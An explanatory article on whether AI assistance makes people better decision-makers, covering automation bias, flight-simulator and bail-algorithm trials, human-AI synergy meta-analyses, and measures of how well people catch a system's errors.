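# Capability and control in deployed AI systems: testing whether assistance makes people better decision-makers

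## What it means to become a better decision-maker with AI

Banks, hospitals, courts and employers use AI systems to advise the people who make their decisions. The system produces a score, a diagnosis or a recommendation, and a person then decides, usually with the formal right to disagree. Psychologists and engineers studied this arrangement for decades before modern AI, mostly in cockpits and control rooms. Much of their work concerns the practical problem that good advice can make people better at deciding but can also leave them approving decisions in which they had no real part.

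In consumer credit, for example, the German agency SCHUFA calculates scores that predict how likely people are to repay a loan and passes them to lenders. One lender turned down a woman, identified in court as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data and erase some of it as incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined the method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets and said that its partners made the actual lending decisions. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which sets out these facts in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The court relied on a finding that a low score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal (quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2023), and therefore treated the score itself as an automated decision.

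Suppose a loan officer signed OQ's refusal. She had the authority to lend anyway, but she had only the score, not the reasons for it. The German court that referred the case pointed out that the lender could not have explained the score to OQ because it did not have that information. If the score had been high, the officer would have signed an approval, so her judgement made no difference to the decision even though she signed it.

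The officer lacks both capability and control. Capability is what a person can judge correctly, with the system's help or after using it. Control means that the person's own judgement affects the decision, which takes more than the formal right to decide. A person can have one without the other. With the whole file and good training, the officer may see that the score is wrong but still sign because the bank's software will not accept an override. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes a similar case in medicine, in which a physician disputes a diagnosis and the system blocks the correction from taking effect. An officer who overrides scores on a hunch has control, but applicants may be worse off for it.

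An officer who reads every file carefully will still agree with a good score nearly all the time, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that she has lost control. Her control depends on whether she is able to form her own judgment and on what happens when it differs from the score. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for processes in which people serve only as a rubber stamp. He argues, for example, that border police who receive software-generated leads on airline passengers follow them in practice, although in theory they can ignore them. His evidence comes partly from conversations with people who know the field, which is weaker than a measurement. But he also cites a figure from the EU's border agency that a guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, which leaves little room for discretion, whatever the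 rules say.

Automation can increase without reducing human control. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) describes a framework by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman that puts the two on separate axes. A modern digital camera offers a lot of both, since it adjusts the exposure and steadies the image while the photographer still decides what picture to take.

### Three senses of "better"

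A bank that says its officers decide better with the system's score could mean three things. It could mean that they make better decisions while they have the score. It could mean that they have become better at recognising applicants whom the system scores wrongly. The error-catching rate measures this as the share of cases the system gets wrong that the person gets right. Or it could mean that, without the score, the officers would now judge applications better than they used to.

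Decisions while assisted are the easiest of these to improve, because an officer who copies a good system gets good results without judging anything. Suppose the system is right on 90 applications in 100 and she would be right on 75 alone. Copying it raises her score to 90. Her error-catching rate is zero, though alone she would probably have got some of the other ten cases right. After a few years of copying, her unaided accuracy may also have fallen below 75. Her assisted score would still be 90, so measuring that alone would miss both losses.

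Improving the system can make this worse. The more reliable it is, the less often a check turns anything up, and the more checking feels like wasted effort. So errors become rarer while each one becomes more likely to get through. That may be a perfectly good trade if the errors are cheap and scattered. It looks much less good if they fall again and again on the same kind of applicant, or if the system might one day be unavailable. (Nor is the damage inevitable. A system that points to something in the file which the officer then learns to look for could improve her in every sense at once.)

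### Relying too much and too little

Whether a person follows the system and whether the system is right are separate facts, and together they give the standard vocabulary.

| | System is right | System is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows it | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| Person rejects it | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

These labels describe only outcomes, not how carefully anyone thought. If the system is right in 90 cases out of 100, an officer who always follows its advice will show "appropriate reliance" in those 90, so the term is only meaningful across a set of cases that includes errors. Rejecting a wrong answer is also not quite the same as catching the error, since the officer may replace it with another wrong answer.

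The distinction goes back at least to 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley published a paper on the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. They used "misuse" to mean overreliance, which leads to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. They used "disuse" to mean neglecting automation that would have helped, and attributed much of it to false alarms. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 checks, and an alarm always detects it but also goes off in 1% of normal checks. There will be about ten false alarms for every real one. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is being fairly reasonable, but may miss a real fault. They used "abuse" to mean designers and managers automating whatever they can without due regard for how people will perform in the job that remains.

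Underreliance has become more harmful as AI systems have improved. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* cites a study of lung cancer diagnosis from CT scans in which experienced radiologists were right about 60% of the time and an AI system about 80%. At those accuracies, when the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, the system will be right more often than the radiologist. The article suggests that people with legal and ethical responsibility for a decision may still use their control to override a more accurate system, partly because they feel they ought to contribute something.

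Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's recommendation over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) add that people do this even when the contrary evidence is more accurate. Automation bias is one explanation for overreliance, but people can also follow a wrong answer without being biased if they have no means of knowing better.

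Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite what the check shows. A loan officer commits one if she refuses an applicant because the system reports an unpaid debt, when the receipt is in the file. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the system did not flag it, as when she accepts a forged payslip because no fraud warning appeared. Omissions are easy to overlook because the person had no recommendation to follow and took the lack of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong.

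### The flight-simulator experiments

To show that people are biased towards a machine, an experimenter has to give them better evidence and see whether they use it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) did this with a simulated flight task. The details below are from *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA.

Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. They pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or they passed a waypoint. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong prompt for another six. The table gives the average number of correct responses. Where the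 report gives errors, the number correct is the number of events minus the errors.

| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt from the aid | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 with no prompt | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 with a wrong prompt | 2.08 | about 6 (no prompt to follow) |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

People with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for people without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, its users followed it 65% of the time, even though accurate gauges were on the same screen.

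The abstract of the 1999 article says that people without the aid outperformed those with it. That is true of the six unannounced events. Across all 100 it is the other way round, by five events. So the experiment is a clean case of people making better decisions while assisted and getting worse at handling the system's failures. It also suggests how much the overall benefit owes to the aid's reliability. If people had gone on behaving in the same way, their advantage would have disappeared once the aid failed on about one event in five, where in the experiment it failed on 12 in 100. (They would probably not have gone on behaving in the same way, so this is only a rough guide.)

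The students' stated opinions do not suggest that they trusted the aid too much. They guessed that it was about 81% reliable at announcing events, when it was 94% reliable, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by about as much, yet they followed it anyway. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. These are correlations among 39 people, but they fit the idea that the students had handed the job of checking to the aid.

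Professional pilots in a more realistic test did much the same as the students who played a simple simulator for course credit. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alert system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The pilots had just been reminded that five other indicators of fire were available, but nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

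Skitka's group then tested remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member, telling students to verify every prompt, and displaying the word "Verify" on the screen made no difference to either kind of error. Only explicit training about automation bias helped. It cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not reduce omission errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires human overseers to remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on a system's output. These results suggest that such awareness makes people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss what the system does not flag.

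### Delegation, surrender and lost practice

It can be reasonable to rely on a machine without checking every answer, as people do when they use a calculator for long division. In what psychologists call cognitive offloading, a person deliberately hands over a defined piece of the work and goes on reasoning with the result. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, contrast this with cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treats it as their own. They see surrender as broader than automation bias, which shows up as particular errors, because surrender is a general disposition to let the system do the thinking and is present even when the answers happen to be right.

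Sensible delegation is hard to tell apart from surrender in practice, and Shaw and Nave use navigation apps to illustrate both. While the system is right, an officer who has sensibly delegated a calculation looks the same as one who has stopped thinking. Wrong answers separate them better, which is why Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether their chatbot was correct. But someone who checked a wrong answer and found it convincing still looks like someone who never checked. A more useful test is arguably whether the person knows what she has handed over and what would make her take it back. Shaw and Nave also grant that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best policy.

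Even sensible delegation can leave people less able to take over when a system fails, a problem Bainbridge (1983) described in *Ironies of Automation* long before chatbots. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control and operators monitored them and stepped in when something failed. She argued that skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people easily retrieve only what they use often. Yet operators take over when something is wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who steps in during an emergency doesn't have that time.

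Bainbridge thought that watching for errors was no easier. People cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. And if the designers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is unclear how she is supposed to tell which of its decisions to accept, a job Bainbridge called "impossible".

Bainbridge argued from earlier studies of control rooms and attention, and she did not measure how fast anyone's judgement declines. (Shaw and Nave cite more recent work on doctors who use AI in endoscopy.) But her argument explains why decisions can improve while the people making them get worse at deciding, even when nobody is careless. The automated plants of 1983 were monitored by former manual operators, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could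 not be expected to have. Similarly, a loan officer who starts work after the score is introduced may never get the practice needed to build the skill. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

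## Comparing the person alone, the system alone and the two together

A hospital that gives its radiologists an AI system can compare their assisted work with how they did without the system and how the system would do without them. A full test therefore has three arms, or groups of decisions. In the first, the person decides alone. In the second, the system decides alone. In the third, the person sees the system's output and makes the final decision. Augmentation is how much better the assisted person does than the person alone, and synergy is how much better the assisted person does than either the person or the system alone, whichever is better.

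An AI system can produce a lot of augmentation but no synergy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds. The table also includes the flight-simulator experiment from the previous section. That experiment didn't test the aid alone, but the aid gave a correct prompt for 88 of the 100 events, so it would have scored 88%.

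| Task | Person alone | System alone | Assisted person | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |
| Flight simulator | 83.7% | 88% | 88.7% | +5.0 | +0.7 |

The system alone would have sorted the hotel reviews more accurately than people using it did, but without the system-alone column, this task looks like the biggest success. The bird task is the only clear case in which the person and the system together did better than either alone. In the flight simulator, students using the aid scored less than one point higher than the aid alone.

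Augmentation is still the right measure for some purposes. If the law requires a judge to decide, the system alone isn't an option, so the practical question is whether the judge decides better with the system than without it. Measuring the system alone is useful even then, because it shows whether the requirement reduces accuracy and by how much.

### What the experiments show on average

Single experiments vary a lot, so Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured all three arms. The experiments scored people in different units, so Vaccaro and colleagues compared them using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.5 means the average assisted person does better than about 69%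 of people working alone.

In October 2026 the same team published an update that covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the original. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find the papers and extract the results.

| | 2024 analysis (mostly not generative AI) | 2026 analysis (generative AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, g (95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
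| Evidence for it | 370 effects | 1,955 effects from 420 papers |
| Synergy, g (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Evidence for it | 370 effects | 171 effects from 54 experiments |

Both times, people performed better on average with assistance than without it, but worse than the person or the system alone, whichever was better. Using the higher of two noisy scores as the baseline slightly inflates it, so a little of the shortfall may be an artefact. The change from −0.23 to −0.35 is not good evidence of a trend, because the intervals overlap and the studies are different.

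Only 171 of the effects in the 2026 analysis, about 9%, come from experiments that also tested the system alone. The rest can show that people did better with generative AI, but not whether the people added anything to what the system could do alone. The 0.53 and the −0.35 therefore don't cover the same set of experiments, and those that tested the system alone may differ from the others in ways that affect the result.

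### When combining them helps

In the 2024 analysis, synergy depended heavily on whether people or the system performed better alone. It averaged +0.46 when people were better and −0.54 when the system was. Synergy could never be positive if assisted people always landed between their own score and the system's, so the people in the first group must have been choosing fairly well when to follow the system. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the system. This fits the results for both the birds and the hotel reviews, and it supports Bainbridge's objection to asking operators to check a computer that decides better than they do.

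Synergy also varied with the type of task. It averaged −0.27 for decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options, and +0.19 for creating things such as text or images. The average for creation tasks comes from only 34 effects and could easily be zero, but the difference between the two averages is statistically significant. In more than 95% of the systems studied, the human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the system in advance, and their average synergy of +0.22 was too uncertain to support a firm conclusion.

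The 2026 analysis has more evidence on that last point. Experiments with some division of labour showed greater augmentation and synergy. Augmentation was also greater when the system was stronger than the person. Crowdworkers gained less than other participants. Augmentation was greater when the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference.

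These patterns don't show that dividing the work or adding explanations causes better results. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately, without correcting for the number of comparisons, and the features overlap. For example, an experiment that splits up the task may also use a better model or more skilled participants. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the patterns as ideas to test in controlled experiments.

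### How far to trust the averages

Results vary widely between experiments. The 2026 analysis estimated that real differences between experiments, rather than chance, account for about 93% of the variation in augmentation and 94% in synergy (the I² statistic). A bank can therefore learn little from the average about what will happen to its own loan officers. The estimates are also sensitive to outliers, and synergy rises from −0.35 to −0.20 when the eight most unusual of the 54 experiments are removed.

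The gain from augmentation may be somewhat overstated. Small experiments reported larger gains than big ones, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. A standard method for filling in such studies added none, but Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't rule out missing studies. They also included only peer-reviewed papers in English. Peer review takes time, so many of the models in these experiments are probably well behind the ones people now use.

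AI agents screened 15,495 records, read the 2,403 that looked relevant and kept 420. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and had an agent built on a different company's model check another 30. That agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. These results are encouraging, but the checks were small and give little indication of how many eligible studies the agents missed. Two models may also make the same mistakes.

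For the question of capability, the most important gap in these experiments is that they measure how people perform only while they have the system. Vaccaro and colleagues say that their estimates do not establish what happens to learning or skill retention.

### Decisions without an answer key

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows which hotel reviews are fake and can check every answer. Courts can't check every bail decision this way, because if a judge demands bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway, nobody finds out.

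A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, is the best worked example of how to get round this. People arrested there first appear before a judge (technically a court commissioner), who chooses between a signature bond, which only requires them to sign a promise to return to court, and cash bail, which requires them to deposit money before they can go. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then combines the scores with local considerations to recommend one or the other.

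*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) was the first published analysis of the trial. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) then used the trial to develop a general method for comparing the person alone, the system alone and the assisted person.

The method starts by defining an error. Each arrested person has two potential outcomes, what they would do after a signature bond and what they would do after cash bail, but only one of these happens. Ben-Michael and colleagues score the judge's decision against what the person would do after a signature bond. If the person would commit no new crime, the signature bond is correct and cash bail is a false positive. If they would commit one, cash bail is correct and the signature bond is a false negative.

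The judge's decision limits what the researcher can observe. The researcher can see whether someone given a signature bond commits a crime, but not what someone given cash bail would have done with a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Researchers can't infer the missing outcomes from similar people who got signature bonds, because the judge may have treated them differently for reasons that are not in the data. In Dane County the judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the person's job and family.

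The trial deals with this by randomising whether the judge sees the recommendation and leaving the decision to the judge. Court staff calculated the assessment for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so the even and odd cases should be alike in every other respect. The trial is also single-blind: the arrested person doesn't know whether the judge saw a recommendation, so it can affect their later behaviour only by changing the judge's decision. This assumption may not always hold. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the judge received the assessment, the prosecution and defence lawyers could see it too, so a lawyer could have told a client about it.

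### Measuring a change in errors nobody can count

The counts below, from Imai and colleagues, concern new crimes and show how the comparison works. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a slightly updated version of the data.

| What happened | Judge alone (943 cases) | Judge with recommendation (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime (error) | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime (correct) | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
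| Cash bail (correct or an error, nobody knows) | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Only the false negatives can be counted, and they fell by 1.1 percentage points. Any false positives are among the people who got cash bail. Without the recommendation, there could have been from 0 to 238 false positives, so the judge's total error rate could have been anywhere from 22% to 48%.

But the change in false positives is not hidden. Chance decided which cases came with a recommendation, so both groups should contain the same share of people who would commit no crime after a signature bond. Every one of those people either got a signature bond, which was correct, or got cash bail, which was a false positive. If the share who correctly got a signature bond rises by 0.7 points, the share who wrongly got cash bail must fall by 0.7 points. As an equation:

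False positives with the recommendation − false positives without it = correct signature bonds without it − correct signature bonds with it

The two changes add up to 1.7 points fewer errors with the recommendation. Readers who consider unnecessary bail more or less serious than a new crime can weight the change in false positives accordingly before adding.

A fall of 1.7 points could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation on these raw counts gives a standard error of about 3.7 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of nine points to a rise of almost six. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who adjusted for the characteristics of each case, found no significant improvement overall or for men, women, white or non-white people separately. The trial therefore gives no good reason to think that the recommendation made the judge more accurate.

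The algorithm's recommendation did influence the judge, however. The judge's decisions matched it in 69.9% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and 75.5% when the judge had, a difference of 5.6 points with a standard error of 2.0. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the paper, gives the counts behind these figures. With the recommendation, the judge was less likely to give a signature bond where the algorithm advised bail, and also less likely to set bail where it advised a signature bond. These shifts cancelled out, and the judge gave 705 signature bonds in each group. So the recommendation seems to have changed who had to pay bail, but not how many people had to or how often the decision was right.

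The judge went against the recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where it was available, so the judge seems to have kept a good deal of control without any measurable gain in capability.

### Why the system alone is harder to score

Judges made every decision in the Dane County study, so it had no system-alone arm. But researchers know what the algorithm would have recommended in every case, which lets them partly assess how it would have performed alone.

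The judge decided alone in 943 cases. When the algorithm agreed with the judge, both were right or both were wrong, so these cases don't affect which of them made more errors. In 195 cases the algorithm recommended cash bail but the judge gave a signature bond. The researchers can see what those people did next, so they know who was right. In the other 89 cases, or 9.4% of the total, the algorithm recommended a signature bond but the judge set cash bail, so the researchers can't see whether those people would have committed a crime after a signature bond. The judge was right about any who would have, which could be anywhere from none to all of the 89, and the algorithm was right about the rest.

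The difference between their error rates can therefore lie anywhere in a range about 19 points wide (twice 9.4, because each case moves one error from the judge's side to the algorithm's). The cases with a recommendation narrow this range because they contain the same mix of people and more of their outcomes are visible, since the judge gave more signature bonds where the algorithm advised them. Using both groups narrows the range to about 15 points or less. It's narrowest when the judge rarely sets bail against the algorithm's advice.

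Even with these wide bounds, Ben-Michael and colleagues could show that the algorithm alone would have produced more false positives than the judge, demanding unnecessary bail from more people. They could not show that it would have produced fewer false negatives in return.

Whether that makes the algorithm worse overall depends on how much unnecessary bail matters. Ben-Michael and colleagues find that, for new crimes, the judge clearly does better only if demanding bail unnecessarily is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime after a signature bond. The threshold is 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crimes. Below these thresholds, the result is unclear. If the two errors count equally, the judge does better on violent crime, and the other two comparisons are unclear. The data do not favour the algorithm at any weight between 0.01 and 100.

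The same method can score a system that nobody used in the trial, as long as someone can work out what it would have recommended. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried this with Llama 3, an open language model, and found that the model too would have set unnecessary bail more often than the judge. This is weak evidence about what AI could do in court today, because Llama 3 is now an old model and was given only the inputs to the risk assessment, while the judge also had the police account and whatever the lawyers said.

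### What the full trial added

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial, and present their analysis as an illustration of the method. Griffin and colleagues reported on the full trial and found the same modest shift towards the recommendations. Among people with the second-highest score for new crimes, for example, 45% got a signature bond when the assessment was available, compared with 58% when it was not. But 28% of people committed a new crime with the assessment available and 27% without it, and there was no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

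Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely explanations. One is that the assessment did not predict risk well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court were only modestly more likely to miss it. The other is that bail hardly changes what people do. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave after a signature bond but not after cash bail, and that the other 95% would behave the same under both.

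If that is right, comparing crime rates is a poor way to tell whether a judge is deciding better. A judge who became much better at spotting risky people would set bail for more of them, but they would still commit their crimes. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring each decision against what the person would have done after a signature bond. But this method counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime after a signature bond, even if they would also commit it after paying bail. They acknowledge that a full definition of a correct decision might need both potential outcomes, and say that this would take stronger assumptions. The limitation is serious for a judge in Dane County, because predicting who will offend is only useful if the available decision can prevent the crime.

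### Randomising cases or randomising people

The Dane County trial randomised cases, so the same judge worked with the recommendation on some and without it on others. This has a big practical advantage. The judge serves as their own comparison, and differences between lenient and strict judges can't distort the result. It even works with one judge, which is how many took part in the data Imai and colleagues analysed, according to Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. (It does mean that the results may say more about that judge than about judges.)

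The disadvantage is that after a few hundred recommendations, a judge may have picked up the algorithm's way of weighing a criminal record and apply it to cases where no recommendation is available. The "judge alone" arm then no longer measures how judges decide without the system. A judge who wants to treat everyone consistently might instead ignore the recommendations, because they come with only half the cases. Either way, the trial shows little effect, though the system might have a large one if a court used it for every case.

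Raji and Liu describe three ways in which earlier cases could change how readily a judge follows a recommendation. The judge may follow recommendations more as a larger share of cases come with them. The judge may follow them less after many high-risk warnings, because there is a limit to how many the judge can act on, or less after seeing the system make mistakes. In an extreme version of the first, a judge ignores the system until more than 60% of cases come with a recommendation and then always follows it. A trial that provides recommendations in half the cases would find no effect.

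Imai and colleagues looked for signs that earlier cases had affected later decisions and found none, but they acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect such an effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only each person's first arrest in the data. This prevents a judge's memory of the same person's earlier score from affecting the results, but not the judge's memory of other people's scores.

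The error can go in either direction. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) works out its size in some simple models. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and constant use makes people 20 percentage points more likely to follow it than they were at first. In a long trial that assists half the cases, the increase is only 10 points, so people follow the system 10 points less often than they would after a full introduction. Each of those points would have added 0.6 points of accuracy (0.8 for the cases the system gets right, minus 0.2 for those it gets wrong), so the trial understates the benefit by six points. If people instead start to ignore the system because of its mistakes, the trial overstates the benefit, because people who use it all the time would ignore it more.

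Randomising people avoids the problem, because some judges get the system for every case and others never do, so neither group switches back and forth. But judges differ from one another much more than one judge differs from case to case, so this design needs many more people. Participants may also talk to each other, in which case researchers may have to randomise whole courts or hospitals. Raji and Liu point to a compromise used by economists, which is to randomly assign each group a different proportion of assisted cases, then randomise which cases within the group are assisted. This would show whether the effect grows as the system becomes more common.

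Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 accounted for how people change with repeated use. They propose measuring four effects, each by comparing two groups of people at the same point in time.

| Effect | One group | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Has had the system for every case so far | Has never had it |
| Immediate | Has it now for the first time | Has never had it |
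| Habituation | Has had the system for every case so far | Has it now for the first time |
| Skilling | Had it for every earlier case, but not this one | Has never had it |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and the habituation effect. Suppose a system raises accuracy by eight points when people first use it, but habituation has since reduced that gain by five. An ordinary trial would show a gain of three points, which might look like a modest success. A hospital that knew the other two numbers would see that something was going wrong and could investigate, for example by interviewing staff to find out whether they had come to trust the system too much or had started to ignore it. The skilling effect is the only one of the four that measures unaided ability. If it's negative, people who have used the system now decide worse without it than people who never had it.

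To estimate all four, Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomly assigning people to have the system throughout, never have it, start at different times or stop at different times. The main drawback of this "stepped double wedge" design is that it needs many people. In their simulations of growing automation bias, it needed about 175 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising cases when habits were strong, and about 3,700 when they were weak. A county with one judge can't run it, but randomising cases there is still far better than not running a trial. A hospital network with hundreds of doctors could run it, and would learn things about how its doctors change that it couldn't learn from the other designs. The design assumes a fixed system that gives a single recommendation, so it would need further work to test a chatbot that adapts to each user.

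## Scoring people separately when the system is right and when it is wrong

In the flight-simulator experiment, students with the aid did better overall than students without it, but worse on the events the aid got wrong. A single accuracy figure would not have shown the second result.

Two separate scores avoid this problem. In the notation of Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, q1 is the person's accuracy on the cases the system gets right, and q0 is the error-catching rate. If s is the system's accuracy, then:

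Person's overall accuracy = s × q1 + (1 − s) × q0

When s is high, q0 has little weight and can collapse without much effect on the total.

### A worked example

Suppose a loan officer judges 1,000 applications, and the system is right on 850 of them. (The numbers are invented.)

| Applications | Officer alone | Officer with the system |
|---|---|---|
| 850 the system gets right | 625 correct (q1 = 73.5%) | 816 correct (q1 = 96%) |
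| 150 the system gets wrong | 75 correct (q0 = 50%) | 30 correct (q0 = 20%) |
| All 1,000 | 700 correct (70%) | 846 correct (84.6%) |

Augmentation is 14.6 points, which would please most banks. Synergy is −0.4 points, because the system alone would have got 850 right. But the officer now catches a fifth of the system's errors, down from half.

Whether assistance helps overall depends partly on how often the system is right. Assistance adds 22.5 points where the system is right (96 − 73.5) and takes away 30 where it is wrong (50 − 20). If s is the share of cases the system gets right, the two effects cancel out when 22.5 × s = 30 × (1 − s), which gives s = 30 ÷ 52.5, or about 57%. Below that accuracy, the officer does better alone.

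This assumes that q0 and q1 stay the same when the system gets worse. They probably wouldn't if the officer noticed, since she would check more. But she might not notice if, for example, the bank started lending to a new kind of applicant and the system was right about only half of them. At the same conditional rates, she would then be right 58% of the time with the system and 62% without it.

Whether assistance helps the bank also depends on what the mistakes cost. Assistance adds 191 correct decisions when the system is right and loses 45 when it is wrong. If all mistakes cost the same, the net gain is large. But the bank is worse off if each of the 45 extra missed errors costs more than about 4.2 times (191 ÷ 45) as much as a mistake that assistance prevents. That could happen if the system's errors were mostly on very large loans.

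### Opportunity and risk

A bank can use the same counts to work out how much it could gain by choosing between the officer's answer and the system's. Shi and colleagues define the opportunity as the share of all cases in which the person is right and the system is wrong, and the risk as the share in which the person is wrong and the system is right. For the officer alone, the opportunity is 7.5% (75 of 1,000 cases) and the risk is 22.5% (225 cases).

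A perfect selector would pick the right answer whenever either the officer or the system has it. Both are right on 625 cases. The officer alone is right on another 75 (the opportunity), for a total of 700, and the system alone is right on another 225 (the risk), for a total of 850. The perfect selector would be right on all 925, which is 75 more than the system and 225 more than the officer. Its gain over the better source is always the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, here 7.5 percentage points.

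After assistance, the opportunity is 30 cases and the risk is 34, so a perfect selector could get only 880 cases right. The officer's answers have become more accurate but less useful as a check on the system. A bank that wants to combine her answers with the system's could get more cases right if it collects hers before she sees the system's.

Accuracy alone doesn't show this, because two equally accurate sources can make all the same mistakes. If the unaided officer's errors were unrelated to the system's, they would both be wrong on the same cases about 45 times (30% of 150). In the example, they are both wrong on 75 cases, because some applications are hard for everyone. With assistance, the officer makes far fewer errors, so unrelated errors would overlap on only about 23 cases, but the actual overlap rises to 120.

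### Experiments with planted errors

Systems tend to fail on hard cases, so a low q0 may just mean that the cases were difficult. Shaw and Nave avoided this problem by deciding at random when their chatbot would be wrong. Their three experiments and a small extra online sample involved 1,372 people in total.

Participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with access to the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, could consult it on any question. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

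The table shows accuracy in the first and third experiments. The advice columns include every question on which the chatbot was available, whether or not the participant opened it.

| Group | Alone | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, ordinary conditions | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

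In the first experiment, 359 people answered questions in a laboratory, about a third of them without a chatbot. Those who had the chatbot opened it on just over half of the questions. When they consulted it, they followed its advice 93% of the time when it was right and about 80% of the time when it was wrong. Access also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, and people who happened to get more faulty advice were not significantly less confident.

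Even here, the average alone would have suggested that the chatbot helped. It was wrong about half the time, so people who had it scored about 51% overall, about five points higher than people without it. At these rates, it would have raised the average score as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time.

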